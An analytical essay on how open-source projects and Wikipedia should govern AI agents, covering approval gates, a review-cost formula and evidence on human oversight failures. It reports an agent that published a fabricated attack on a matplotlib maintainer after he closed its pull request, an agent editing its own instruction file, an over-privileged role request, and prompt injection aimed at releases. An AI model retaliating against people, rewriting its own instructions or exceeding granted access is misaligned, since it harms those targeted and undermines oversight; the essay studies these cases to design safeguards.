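Supporters of tight limits on agents argue that every contribution needs a person who is responsible for it, partly because somebody has to answer questions and fix later faults. LLVM treats the contributor as the author however much of the work a model did. There are also legal reasons. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and according to Scientific Python's guide, only a human can do this. LLVM also makes contributors responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their work, including material that a model has reproduced.

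The best reply is that projects should judge the contribution and not the contributor. TomWikiAssist made a version of this argument after its block, complaining in a blog post quoted by Gizmodo that its edits had been "cited and accurate". Whether or not that was true of its edits, a correct date with a good source is just as useful to a reader if an agent added it. LLVM's examples of good code contributions include a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A maintainer can rely on such a proof without knowing anything about who sent it.

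Most contributions don't come with a proof, and reviewers can't see some of what matters about them. A reviewer can't tell from reading a function whether a model copied it from a product with an incompatible licence. A correct patch also doesn't guarantee that anyone will help fix it if it conflicts with next year's release.

The need for an answerable person gives projects good reason to require an operator they can identify and contact, but it doesn't by itself justify making that person approve every action. The operator of an ordinary Wikipedia bot, for example, is responsible for thousands of edits that she never sees individually. Maintainers would have to contact the operator of a more accurate agent less often, but they would still need an operator, because even an accurate agent can't certify ownership of code or take the blame for a mistake.

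### Review time is scarce

Before language models, LLVM's maintainers often reviewed any change that arrived, because sending one suggested that the sender might become a long-term contributor. An agent's pull request is much weaker evidence of that. Lebleu, who proposed English Wikipedia's guideline, told Reporters' Lab that an agent can run "24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a larger scale than a person with a chatbot could.

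Some projects have responded by limiting the number of contributions. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and other computers, allows each contributor one open AI-assisted pull request at a time. Others no longer accept pull requests at all, and Hora and Robbes cite lazygit and PocketBase as examples. Refusing all pull requests protects the maintainers' time, but it also shuts out careful human contributors.

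Defenders of automation can respond that good bots save volunteers a lot of work. ClueBot NG has used machine learning to fight vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. On Spanish Wikipedia, bots have mostly maintained and improved existing content, and the community has carefully controlled automatic article creation. Scientific Python's guide recommends AI for jobs with a clear pass or fail result, such as getting a failing test to pass. These are good reasons to automate routine jobs that a community has chosen, but much weaker reasons to accept agents that choose their own tasks, because volunteers then have to decide whether each task was worth doing before they can check how well it was done.

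Greater accuracy would weaken the argument from review time, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose a project receives ten agent-written pull requests a week, half of them faulty, and each takes 20 minutes to review. The maintainers then face five faulty requests and just over three hours of work. If better agents make only one in ten requests faulty, but people send 100 a week, the maintainers face ten faulty requests and more than 33 hours of work. They could spend less time on each request as they came to trust the agents, but they would need some evidence that the trust was justified.

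Better agents also make some outside contributions less valuable. Scientific Python's guide advises against opening a pull request for a change that a maintainer could make faster than they could review it. It adds that if a change is trivial for an AI, maintainers could probably run the AI themselves. As agents improve, more changes will be trivial for them. A clear bug report may then help the project more than a patch, since a maintainer who knows the code can assign the bug to an agent and check the result.

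### Beginners' tasks train people

Many projects label easy problems as "good first issues" so that newcomers can learn how the code and the review process work. LLVM bans using AI to fix these issues because they generally aren't urgent, and an automated fix uses up a learning opportunity for little benefit. The policy also discourages contributors from passing a maintainer's feedback to a model, because nobody learns from the exchange. Mozilla similarly bans AI for beginners' tasks, and Scientific Python's guide reports that other projects are dropping the label.

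One could reply that a project exists to serve its users, who would rather have the bug fixed today. Newcomers may also learn well with AI, as earlier programmers did with better editors and search engines. Scientific Python's guide calls the question of how people will learn to code unsolved. It also reminds maintainers that a contributor may be using AI because of a disability or a language barrier. A strict ban on AI for beginners' tasks could discourage the people the label is meant to attract.

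The argument for reserving these tasks still seems sound, mainly because LLVM gives up only some quick fixes to minor problems and keeps a place where new contributors can make a first change. The policy includes no figures on how many of them stay, so the size of the benefit is unclear. More accurate agents would strengthen the argument because they could clear a whole list of easy problems before a beginner had chosen one, which would leave the project with cleaner code but fewer people who understood it.

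### Human-made work as a value in itself

Some contributors want people to make the work even if a machine could do it equally well. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, told Reporters' Lab that Wikipedians consider it important that humans write their content, and hoped readers would come to see the advantages too. copyparty advertises itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". Mastodon's policy refers to the importance of genuine human interaction in everything the project does.

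ClickHouse, a database project, takes the opposite view and describes AI in its policy as a normal tool for developers, comparable to a keyboard. Wikipedia itself has had bot-written articles since at least 2002, when a bot called rambot turned census data into short articles about American towns. Rambot started the vast majority of the site's articles on US towns, cities and counties. But a person designed the template and rambot only filled in the numbers, so people can consistently accept rambot and still object to a model composing whole paragraphs.

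Testing an agent's accuracy could not settle this disagreement, which is about what the members want their project to be. A volunteer community is entitled to prefer human work, much as a choir can refuse to play a recording. That doesn't give other projects a reason to do the same, and the preference is harder to defend when outsiders depend on the result, because someone whose program crashes from a compiler bug cares little about who wrote the fix.

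### Enforcement and the cost of being honest

Bans on AI-assisted contributions are hard to enforce, and they can punish people for disclosing that they used AI. Suppose two contributors send equally good AI-assisted patches to a project that bans them. One discloses the help and has her patch rejected, while the other keeps quiet and gets his merged. Other contributors who notice will learn to keep quiet too.

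Several projects have tried to make disclosure safer. Deno, which runs web code outside a browser, promises that there is no penalty for using AI tools. Electron says it doesn't use disclosure to police their use. Hora and Robbes found four policies, including ClickHouse's, that don't require disclosure, and Scientific Python's guide mentions projects that prefer not to know about AI use so that nobody can single them out later. The guide itself recommends full disclosure, partly because a reviewer who knows which model wrote the code can use a model from a different family to help check it.

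Wikipedia's guideline warns that some people write much as language models do, so editors need more than stylistic signs before they impose sanctions. They should consider whether the text complies with the core content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. In difficult cases, then, editors who enforce a rule about where text came from end up judging the contribution itself.

A rule can be useful even if some people break it undetected, because honest contributors will mostly follow it. LLVM's standard reply also saves maintainers from writing a new explanation each time. Projects can also choose rules that are easier to check. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a rule that lets Wikipedia delete a new page without discussion if it contains certain signs of unreviewed AI text, including a chatbot's remarks to its user, nonsensical citations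 and references to implausible works that don't exist. Any reasonable human reviewer would have removed these, so they are good evidence that nobody read the page properly. The rule is therefore unlikely to affect editors who use AI and check the result carefully.

As agents improve, they will leave fewer such mistakes. That would make a ban on AI-written text harder to enforce, though undetected text would also do less damage. Unattended agents could also become harder to recognise. In the discussion about TomWikiAssist, editors quoted by The Wikipedian noted that an agent doesn't have to edit unusually fast or often to cause concern. Some suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke, and one editor replied that whether it was would make no meaningful difference to how they should proceed.

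## Which actions should need human approval

An operator can be responsible for everything an agent does without approving each action beforehand. But the operator and the project still have to decide which actions need an approval gate, which holds an action until an authorised person accepts it. As with autonomy levels, it is better to decide this separately for each kind of action, based on what could go wrong and who would have to deal with it.

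### What makes an action risky

Mistakes are less serious if someone can undo them easily. A patroller can revert a bad wiki edit in seconds. A maintainer can remove a faulty code change, though this gets harder once other changes depend on it. Nobody can recall an email, or a release that people have already installed. It also matters who has to undo a mistake, because that person is often a volunteer who had no part in it. Even easy repairs can overwhelm one person when there are too many, as the German wiki's moderator found.

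An action is also riskier if it reaches many people before anyone checks it. A fault in code that a maintainer has just merged harms few users until the project makes a release, but then it can spread very fast. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month, according to a maintainer's account copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Many of these roughly 180,000 downloads an hour are probably automatic, but a faulty version could still reach thousands of machines before the first user reported a problem.

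Errors about a named person need more care than errors about a bridge because they harm someone who may never have chosen to take part in the project. The error also remains in existing copies after the page is corrected.

A small change to rules or permissions can have large effects. An agent that gives another account the right to merge code shares responsibility for everything that account later merges. Changing files that instruct agents carries a similar risk. Wagtail keeps such instructions in its repository, and Sasha Levin's patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* proposed a notice telling language models to read the Linux kernel's rules before contributing. An agent that rewrote such a notice would change the instructions for later agents, and the change would look like an ordinary documentation edit.

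Finally, some actions imply a standing that only a person has. A member's vote, a statement of authorship and a comment that begins "I tested this on my laptop" all depend on who is behind them. The other properties affect how much harm a mistake would do, so people can weigh them against the effort of a review, but claims to human standing need a different rule.

### When a review is worth its cost

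A gate is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes. In symbols, an action should need approval when

d × p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, so pL is the average loss per action without a gate. A reviewer prevents only part of that loss because they catch only a share, d, of the errors. The review and the delay cause a loss of their own, c. Both L and c can be measured in hours of people's time, although some losses, such as damage to a reputation, are hard to convert.

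Suppose, for illustration, that an agent labels issues as "bug" or "documentation" and gets 5% of the labels wrong. Each wrong label wastes two hours because the issue goes to the wrong people, and a reviewer would catch 60% of the errors. Reviewing a label then saves an average of 0.6 × 0.05 × 2 hours, or 3.6 minutes. If the review takes five minutes, the project is better off not requiring approval for labels.

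Now suppose the agent wants to publish a release. The chance of a serious fault is only 1%, but maintainers and users would lose 2,000 hours in total to a faulty release. With the same reviewer, the gate saves an average of 0.6 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 12 hours, and the review takes one hour. The release should have a gate even though the agent is five times less likely to get it wrong.

Nobody running a volunteer project will know these numbers precisely, so it helps to work out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. Requiring approval for releases is worthwhile unless the chance of a serious fault is below about 1 in 1,200, or the reviewer catches fewer than one fault in 20. The decision about labels is much less certain, because it changes once the error rate passes about 7%. But a wrong choice there does little harm, since the two options differ by less than two minutes per label.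 The 60% catch rate is also a guess, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may catch far fewer faults.

The delay caused by a review can do more harm than the effort of reviewing. If a person had to approve every revert by Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG, readers would see the vandalism for longer. Mistaken reverts are also easy to undo. A full estimate of c should also include good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

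When an agent will apply the same rule many times, it makes sense for a human to approve the rule once and let the agent apply it, much as Wikipedia approves a bot's task without approving every edit. Suppose an agent uses one rule to label 200 issues, the rule has a 5% chance of being wrong, and correcting the labels would take 100 hours. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save three hours on average by checking the rule beforehand, and the check might take half an hour. This works less well if the agent decides each case afresh, because there is no fixed rule to check.

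An error rate measured in ordinary use can also be misleading when someone is trying to cause an error. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an agent reads and takes as an instruction. The attacker has much more reason to aim for a release, or permission to make one, than for a wrong label. For releases and release permissions, p should therefore be the chance of a bad result when someone is trying to cause it, which may be far higher than the average.

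The person who sets up the gate may not consider everyone's losses, though the formula includes them. If Marta, the operator in the earlier example, reads her agent's comments before it posts them, she spends her own time to save other people's. An operator who considers only the effects on herself may never find a review worthwhile. This is a good reason for projects to set minimum requirements for what agents do in their spaces.

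### Claims that only a person can make

When a project's members vote on a new policy, a vote cast by an agent misrepresents their views, because none of them cast it. This is true even if the agent gives a sensible reason and chooses the option that most members prefer, so that a reviewer would find nothing to correct. An operator with 50 agents could also outvote a small community.

The cost test doesn't work here, because a better model lowers the chance of an error but doesn't make an agent a member. Counting every such vote as an error, with p set to 1, would usually lead to a human approval gate, which is the wrong remedy. A member who agrees with the agent can cast her own vote, while her approval of the agent's vote would add a second vote for the same opinion. The action should therefore be reserved for people.

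The Linux kernel requires a human to certify the origin of code. The sender of each patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the work. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

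Under the same document, an AI assistant can do nearly all the technical work on a bug, but only a person may send the result to the kernel's maintainers. When an assistant looks for bugs, it must try to reproduce any nontrivial ones, then write and test a fix and report anything it couldn't test. It then leaves the result for the person reporting the bug to review, and "must never send anything itself".

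According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the Linux kernel's rules on AI-assisted code grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers insisted on human accountability for patches. Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them. The rules came out with version 7.0 of the kernel, along with an "Assisted-by" line for patches that had AI help.

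A sign-off is only a line of text, so an agent could add one against the rules, and a person could sign a patch without reading it. It still identifies someone who has made a promise about the code, and maintainers can hold that person responsible if the promise turns out to be false. It doesn't show whether the code is good.

People can still use AI to express themselves under these rules. *Guidelines for using AI tools*, in the Python Developer's Guide, allows AI help with writing comments, especially in a language that isn't the contributor's own. The person still decides what to say and can answer for it.

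A community could also give an agent a vote, much as a club can allow voting by proxy, but only the members could decide that, not the agent or its operator. A project has less freedom with a legal certificate, because its members can't decide on their own who can make a legally valid statement.

### The test applied to common actions

The table below applies the cost test and the rule about human standing to eleven actions. The gates are suggestions. The last column gives examples of real rules, and projects may also have rules for the actions where it is blank.

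| Action | Gate | Who may approve | Example of a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | None for public pages; approval for private material | Whoever controls the private material | |
| Draft | None while the draft is private; a person reads it before submission | Operator | Python Developer's Guide: review AI output before opening a pull request or issue |
| Label | None for one label; one check of the rule before a bulk change | Any member | |
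| Comment | Approval before posting | Operator | LLVM: a person must review a tool's comments on other people's code |
| Edit | Approval of each edit, or of a whole task if it follows a fixed rule | Operator for single edits; trusted role for tasks | Wikipedia: bot operators need approval for each task |
| Merge | Approval every time, except for narrow tasks the project has approved | Trusted role (maintainer) | Linux kernel: maintainers choose how to handle each contribution and may reject it outright |
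| Release | Approval every time | Trusted role (maintainer with release rights) | |
| Block a user | Approval every time | Trusted role (administrator or moderator) | |
| Vote | Reserved for people | Nobody; members cast their own votes | |
| Sign off a patch | Reserved for people | Nobody; the human submitter signs | Linux kernel: AI agents must not add the sign-off line |
| Publish about a person | Approval every time | Operator; also a trusted role on the project's own pages | |

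Who should approve an action depends partly on who knows enough to judge it. Marta can check her agent's drafts and comments, but she may not know that a maintainer has already rejected the same idea, so someone from the project has to decide whether to merge. An approver should also have the right to take the action herself. If a newcomer can't merge code, her approval shouldn't allow her agent to merge it.

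An agent's comments should need human approval mainly because reading them takes so little time. Suppose one comment in ten is wrong, and each wrong one wastes half an hour of other people's time. An operator who catches 60% of the errors saves them 1.8 minutes per comment on average, and reading a short comment takes her about a minute. The case for approval is weaker for a status message that always has the same wording, which a project could approve once.

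Blocking a contributor should need human approval, even though a block, like a label, is easy to undo. A block affects a particular person, who may be a newcomer and may not come back, and the decision often depends on judgement. The Python Developer's Guide says that contributors may be blocked if they repeatedly open "unproductive" issues or pull requests. An agent could collect the pull requests in question, but a moderator should decide whether they were unproductive or just a beginner's first attempts.

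The same action can need human approval in one project and not in another. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* do not require disclosure of tools that only fix spelling, rename variables or reformat code, but Wikipedia's bot policy warns against unsupervised spelling corrections. Both rules suit their projects, because kernel maintainers see a correction before it takes effect and Wikipedia has no such check.

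Under the kernel's guidelines, submitters of larger contributions should expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of the work. A maintainer may ask for extra tests, review the change after human-written ones or ask the submitter to explain the code in more detail. Adjusting the depth of review this way saves time where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm.

People who set up approval gates should check what each action triggers, because labels can be misleading too. If adding the label "ready" automatically starts a release, an agent that can add the label can make a release, so adding the label should require the same approval as a release.

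### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he closed its pull request. For new code, matplotlib already required a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes. The project enforced that rule, but the rule had no effect on what the agent published on its own website.

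The dispute began with an issue about replacing one function with a faster equivalent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he found the possible improvement, measured it and wrote it up as a first task for new programmers, which took him longer than changing the code would have. He did this work to help someone learn, and he considered it wasted on an agent.

The agent opened its pull request on 10 February. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's website, describes how it had first used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The automated build failed almost immediately, because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data. A copy of the request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* describes a narrower version, limited to cases that the agent had supposedly verified as safe. It quotes measurements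 from the issue, including one in which the faster function took 36% less time.

Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was for human contributors. According to the agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent then searched his earlier contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that made matplotlib faster. It wrote in the log that he was hypocritical to merge his own 25% improvement and close its 36% one. It didn't mention that the 36% figure came from the issue Shambaugh had written.

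The agent published its attack on 11 February and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. In the comment, it told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). According to Shambaugh's account, as copied by Longterm Wiki, the agent's post attributed his decision to ego, insecurity and fear of competition, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and presented invented details as facts.

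The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth making, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone. A human newcomer would have been disappointed too, but could have learned something from the discussion.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with fake quotations from Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The agent published an apology, but the original attack stayed online.

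#### What the operator claims

The pull request, the post and the comment were all public, but it is much less certain who decided to write the attack. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) says only that an agent "allegedly" wrote it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also urges caution, because people had recently passed off their own activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, as the work of AI.

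Six days after the attack, someone anonymously claimed to be the agent's operator. Shambaugh quotes their statement in a later post, copied in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The person claimed to have set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. By their account, it ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

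The operator also claimed to have given the agent very little guidance. The agent was told to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they responded to the later criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", although the context suggests a missing "not". The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh.

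The operator shared the agent's purported "soul" file, which describes the personality it should adopt. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to "stand down" if it is right. It also lets the agent edit the file, as long as it tells the user. The operator couldn't say when some of the more combative lines had appeared. If the agent wrote them, it changed its own instructions without needing anyone's approval.

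Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent. His evidence for autonomy includes the agent's nearly continuous activity over 59 hours, the speed at which long posts appeared, and a writing style unlike the operator's. But the operator was anonymous, could have invented the statement and the file, and could message the agent throughout. There are no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The percentages are Shambaugh's careful judgement, but he was the person attacked, and some of his evidence comes from the operator.

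#### Who could have stopped the post

Matplotlib's approval requirement kept the agent's code out of the project. Requiring approval for comments could also have kept the link off the pull request. Neither requirement would have kept the post off the agent's website, which matplotlib didn't control. The operator could have required approval before the agent published anything, or withheld the tools it used to publish.

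The cost test supports such a gate. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in 100 attacks somebody, that each attack takes up 50 hours of its target's and other people's time, and that an operator who reads the posts first would catch nine attacks in ten. Reading every post would then save an average of 27 minutes per post. The attack on Shambaugh ran to about 1,100 words, which takes around five minutes to read. But the operator would have spent those five minutes, while the harm fell on Shambaugh, and an anonymous operator could expect few consequences.

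If the operator's story is true, the agent was already reporting comments on its pull requests, and the operator told it to stop asking. Requiring approval would then have helped only if the operator had been willing to review the agent's requests. If the operator ordered the attack, requiring approval would have prevented nothing (d = 0 in the formula), because the person approving the post wanted it published.

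The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record of what had happened. Until the operator came forward, matplotlib's maintainers didn't know whom to contact about the agent.

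## How well human approval works

The worked examples of the cost test are based on a reviewer who catches 60% of an agent's errors, but real reviewers may catch far fewer. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 people each had one chance to stop a dangerous command, and only 13.6% did. They were approving commands from an agent they were using, which differs from reviewing a stranger's pull request, but studies of code review also show that much AI-assisted work gets little human attention. Some reviewers have too little time, some have got used to approving changes, and some trust a change because its explanation is well written.

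### What the approver has to judge

A maintainer who reviews a pull request sees the changed lines, the contributor's description and the test results, and can take a day to decide. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with manual approval sees one command at a time, often while thinking about something else. Both may be unaware of what the agent read or tried beforehand.

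A person approving an agent's action has to judge whether it would work, whether it could do damage and whether anyone wants it. That can take information that isn't on the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. A person reviewing the command might have seen that it was valid and named a real role, but would have had to know what that role allowed to notice the problem. Wiki editors have a similar difficulty with citations, because a sentence that misstates its source looks fine until somebody opens the source.

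Approvers can also reject good work. Projects rarely notice this mistake, since nobody can see how useful an unmerged fix would have been.

### Too little time

Suppose a project receives 12 pull requests a day and each takes 25 minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take five hours. Two volunteers with an hour each can review 4.8, so the backlog grows by 7.2 a day. After 30 days, 216 pull requests are waiting, and a new one would wait 45 days. Two more volunteers would slow the growth to 2.4 a day. To keep up, the original two could spend only ten minutes on each request. CNCF's post on Kyverno points out that low-effort submissions also delay every careful contributor in the queue.

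A company with a similar problem had people review less of its code and automated the review of much of the rest. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

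| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore went into silent approvals, which leave the least evidence of thought. A reviewer can still approve silently after a careful reading, if they find nothing to add.

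He and colleagues take two measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and the merge rate, which they describe as essentially flat, went from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is especially weak evidence, because the overloaded reviewers were the people deciding what to merge. Reverts may not have risen because the lost reviews had caught few serious errors, or because they had caught problems that don't lead to a revert, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. The data can't show which explanation is right.

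A volunteer project would probably cope less well with the same growth. The company could pay for automated review, and its reviewers knew that the author of a faulty change would be at work the next day. Volunteers often review changes from strangers, and they can't hire anyone. Their advantage is that nobody has set them a target for merging code, so they can close a request unread.

Data from open-source projects suggest that review can be even less thorough there. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and human-made pull requests from the same popular GitHub repositories over the same period. Of the merged requests that a person had made with an AI agent, 79.0% had no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8% of those made without AI. Authors who had written none of the project's existing code got the least attention. Nobody else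 commented on 11,817 (87%) of their 13,618 merged AI-assisted requests, and these took a little over four hours to merge on average.

The study doesn't establish that maintainers approve AI-written code from strangers without careful review. Gao and colleagues didn't analyse the reasons for their results, and they suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks. Some contributors may also have been able to merge their own work, since the study looked at who had written the existing lines of code, not who had permission to merge. The AI-assisted requests came from only 1,797 people, compared with 24,000 for the human-made ones, so a few busy contributors could have a large effect on the results.

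Gao and colleagues found the opposite pattern for pull requests opened from an agent's own account. Only 1.3% of these closed without a human comment or review. Part of the contrast may come from how they counted comments. A programmer's remarks on a pull request she opened herself don't count as outside review, but they do count if an agent opened it for her from its own account and she is telling the agent what to fix.

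*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also reports little review, with no recorded activity on 61.38% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories. This is weak confirmation, because both studies start from the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. The paper also notes that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a separate analysis of 224 organisations with AI projects, found a much smaller gap. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mostly from people who submitted a great many pull requests. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators",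 the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about half even in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. A project looking for missing reviews should probably start with its most prolific contributors.

### Habitual acceptance

A reviewer with plenty of time can still stop paying attention. Claude Code's manual mode asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company calls the result "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of requests.

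A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer accepts 97. Measuring how well people review requires testing them with a harmful request, as the experiment with 1,053 paid testers did. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

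Some of that decline may reflect who reached 50 requests, because people who click quickly get there sooner. The testers could have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even a catch rate three times the measured one would be well below 60%.

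These numbers change some results of the cost test. In the earlier example of a software release, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of serious faults still saves 2.7 hours on average for an hour's work, while one who catches 5% only breaks even. An operator who catches 13.6% of her agent's wrong comments spends a minute reading each comment but saves other people only about 25 seconds per comment. Her review is worthwhile only if she catches at least a third of the wrong comments, which requires actually reading them. Clicking "approve" at once takes almost no time but protects almost nobody from wrong comments.

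Experienced users often stop approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

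That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop to ask also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure shows that users catch dangerous actions in time. The data also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting.

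Both Anthropic studies are better evidence about operators than about maintainers. A user approving commands on her own computer wants the agent to succeed and has usually just watched it do several harmless things. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request starts with less goodwill. In Gao and colleagues' data, projects merged only 55.3% of the requests from agents' own accounts, which suggests that maintainers weren't accepting them automatically. They may be more likely to do so with a familiar bot whose last hundred changes were all fine.

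Supervising an agent by interrupting it also works less well when the agent acts in public. If Marta, the operator in the earlier example, is watching her agent edit a file on her computer, she can stop it before a mistake affects anyone else. If the agent posts a comment on an issue, people may have read the comment before she can intervene.

### Trust in work that reads well

A machine's answer can also sway an attentive reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's estimate of risk. The estimate didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. Participants had anchored their own judgement on the estimate. The book also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate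 when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

A pull request description could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent changes the program that crashes on empty files so that it skips them, and writes a clear description of the new safety check with a test that passes. A reviewer who reads the description first will probably confirm that the crash is gone, but she may not ask whether the program should have warned the user that it skipped a file. Reading the original bug report before the description would help, because she would then have her own idea of a good fix to compare with the agent's.

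The evidence for this failure in code review is indirect. Neither experiment involved software, and one result from the company study suggests the opposite. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-made received about 9% more human comments than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers seem to have been warier of labelled AI work, or to have found more in it to discuss. Undue trust may be a bigger problem when a reviewer doesn't know that an AI wrote the code, or when the reviewer is the operator and has been working with the agent all day.

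Warning people about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, may not be enough. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable awareness of this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For a maintainer, the context includes the length of the queue and what the page shows first, both of which a project can change.

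### Green's argument against oversight rules

If people often fail at oversight, a rule that requires it may do harm. Green (2021), a co-author of the experiment with defendants' files, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight required. He argues that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person who is supposed to be in control, and that they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to that person. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says one practical reason for the failure is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

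A shared project could make the same mistake. Suppose its maintainers would normally refuse work from unattended agents, but agree to accept it if the operator ticks a box saying she has reviewed it. If operators catch 13.6% of the faulty submissions, 86.4% still get through. If the rule also encourages people to submit more faulty work, and the number of faulty submissions rises by more than about 16%, the project ends up worse off because the extra faults outnumber those the operators catch. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a weak check can do damage by making people feel safe enough to accept more risk.

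*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the worry that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems by asking when oversight works. It considers the technical design, the individual overseer and the environment. A maintainer with an hour to spare, knowledge of the code and the right to say no is in a much better position than an official with a hundred cases and a manager who expects quick approvals. Green's evidence therefore doesn't show that human review must always fail, but it does mean that whoever relies on the review has to show that it works. Few projects have measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

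A second reply to Green is that a human-in-the-loop rule also establishes who is responsible for a contribution. This reply works better for contributors than for maintainers. A contributor chose to use the agent and could have read its work, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for a fault she would have found by reading it. A maintainer who misses the same fault in the tenth pull request of the evening is closer to Green's overworked official. Blaming him would punish someone who didn't create the risk and had little chance of catching the fault.

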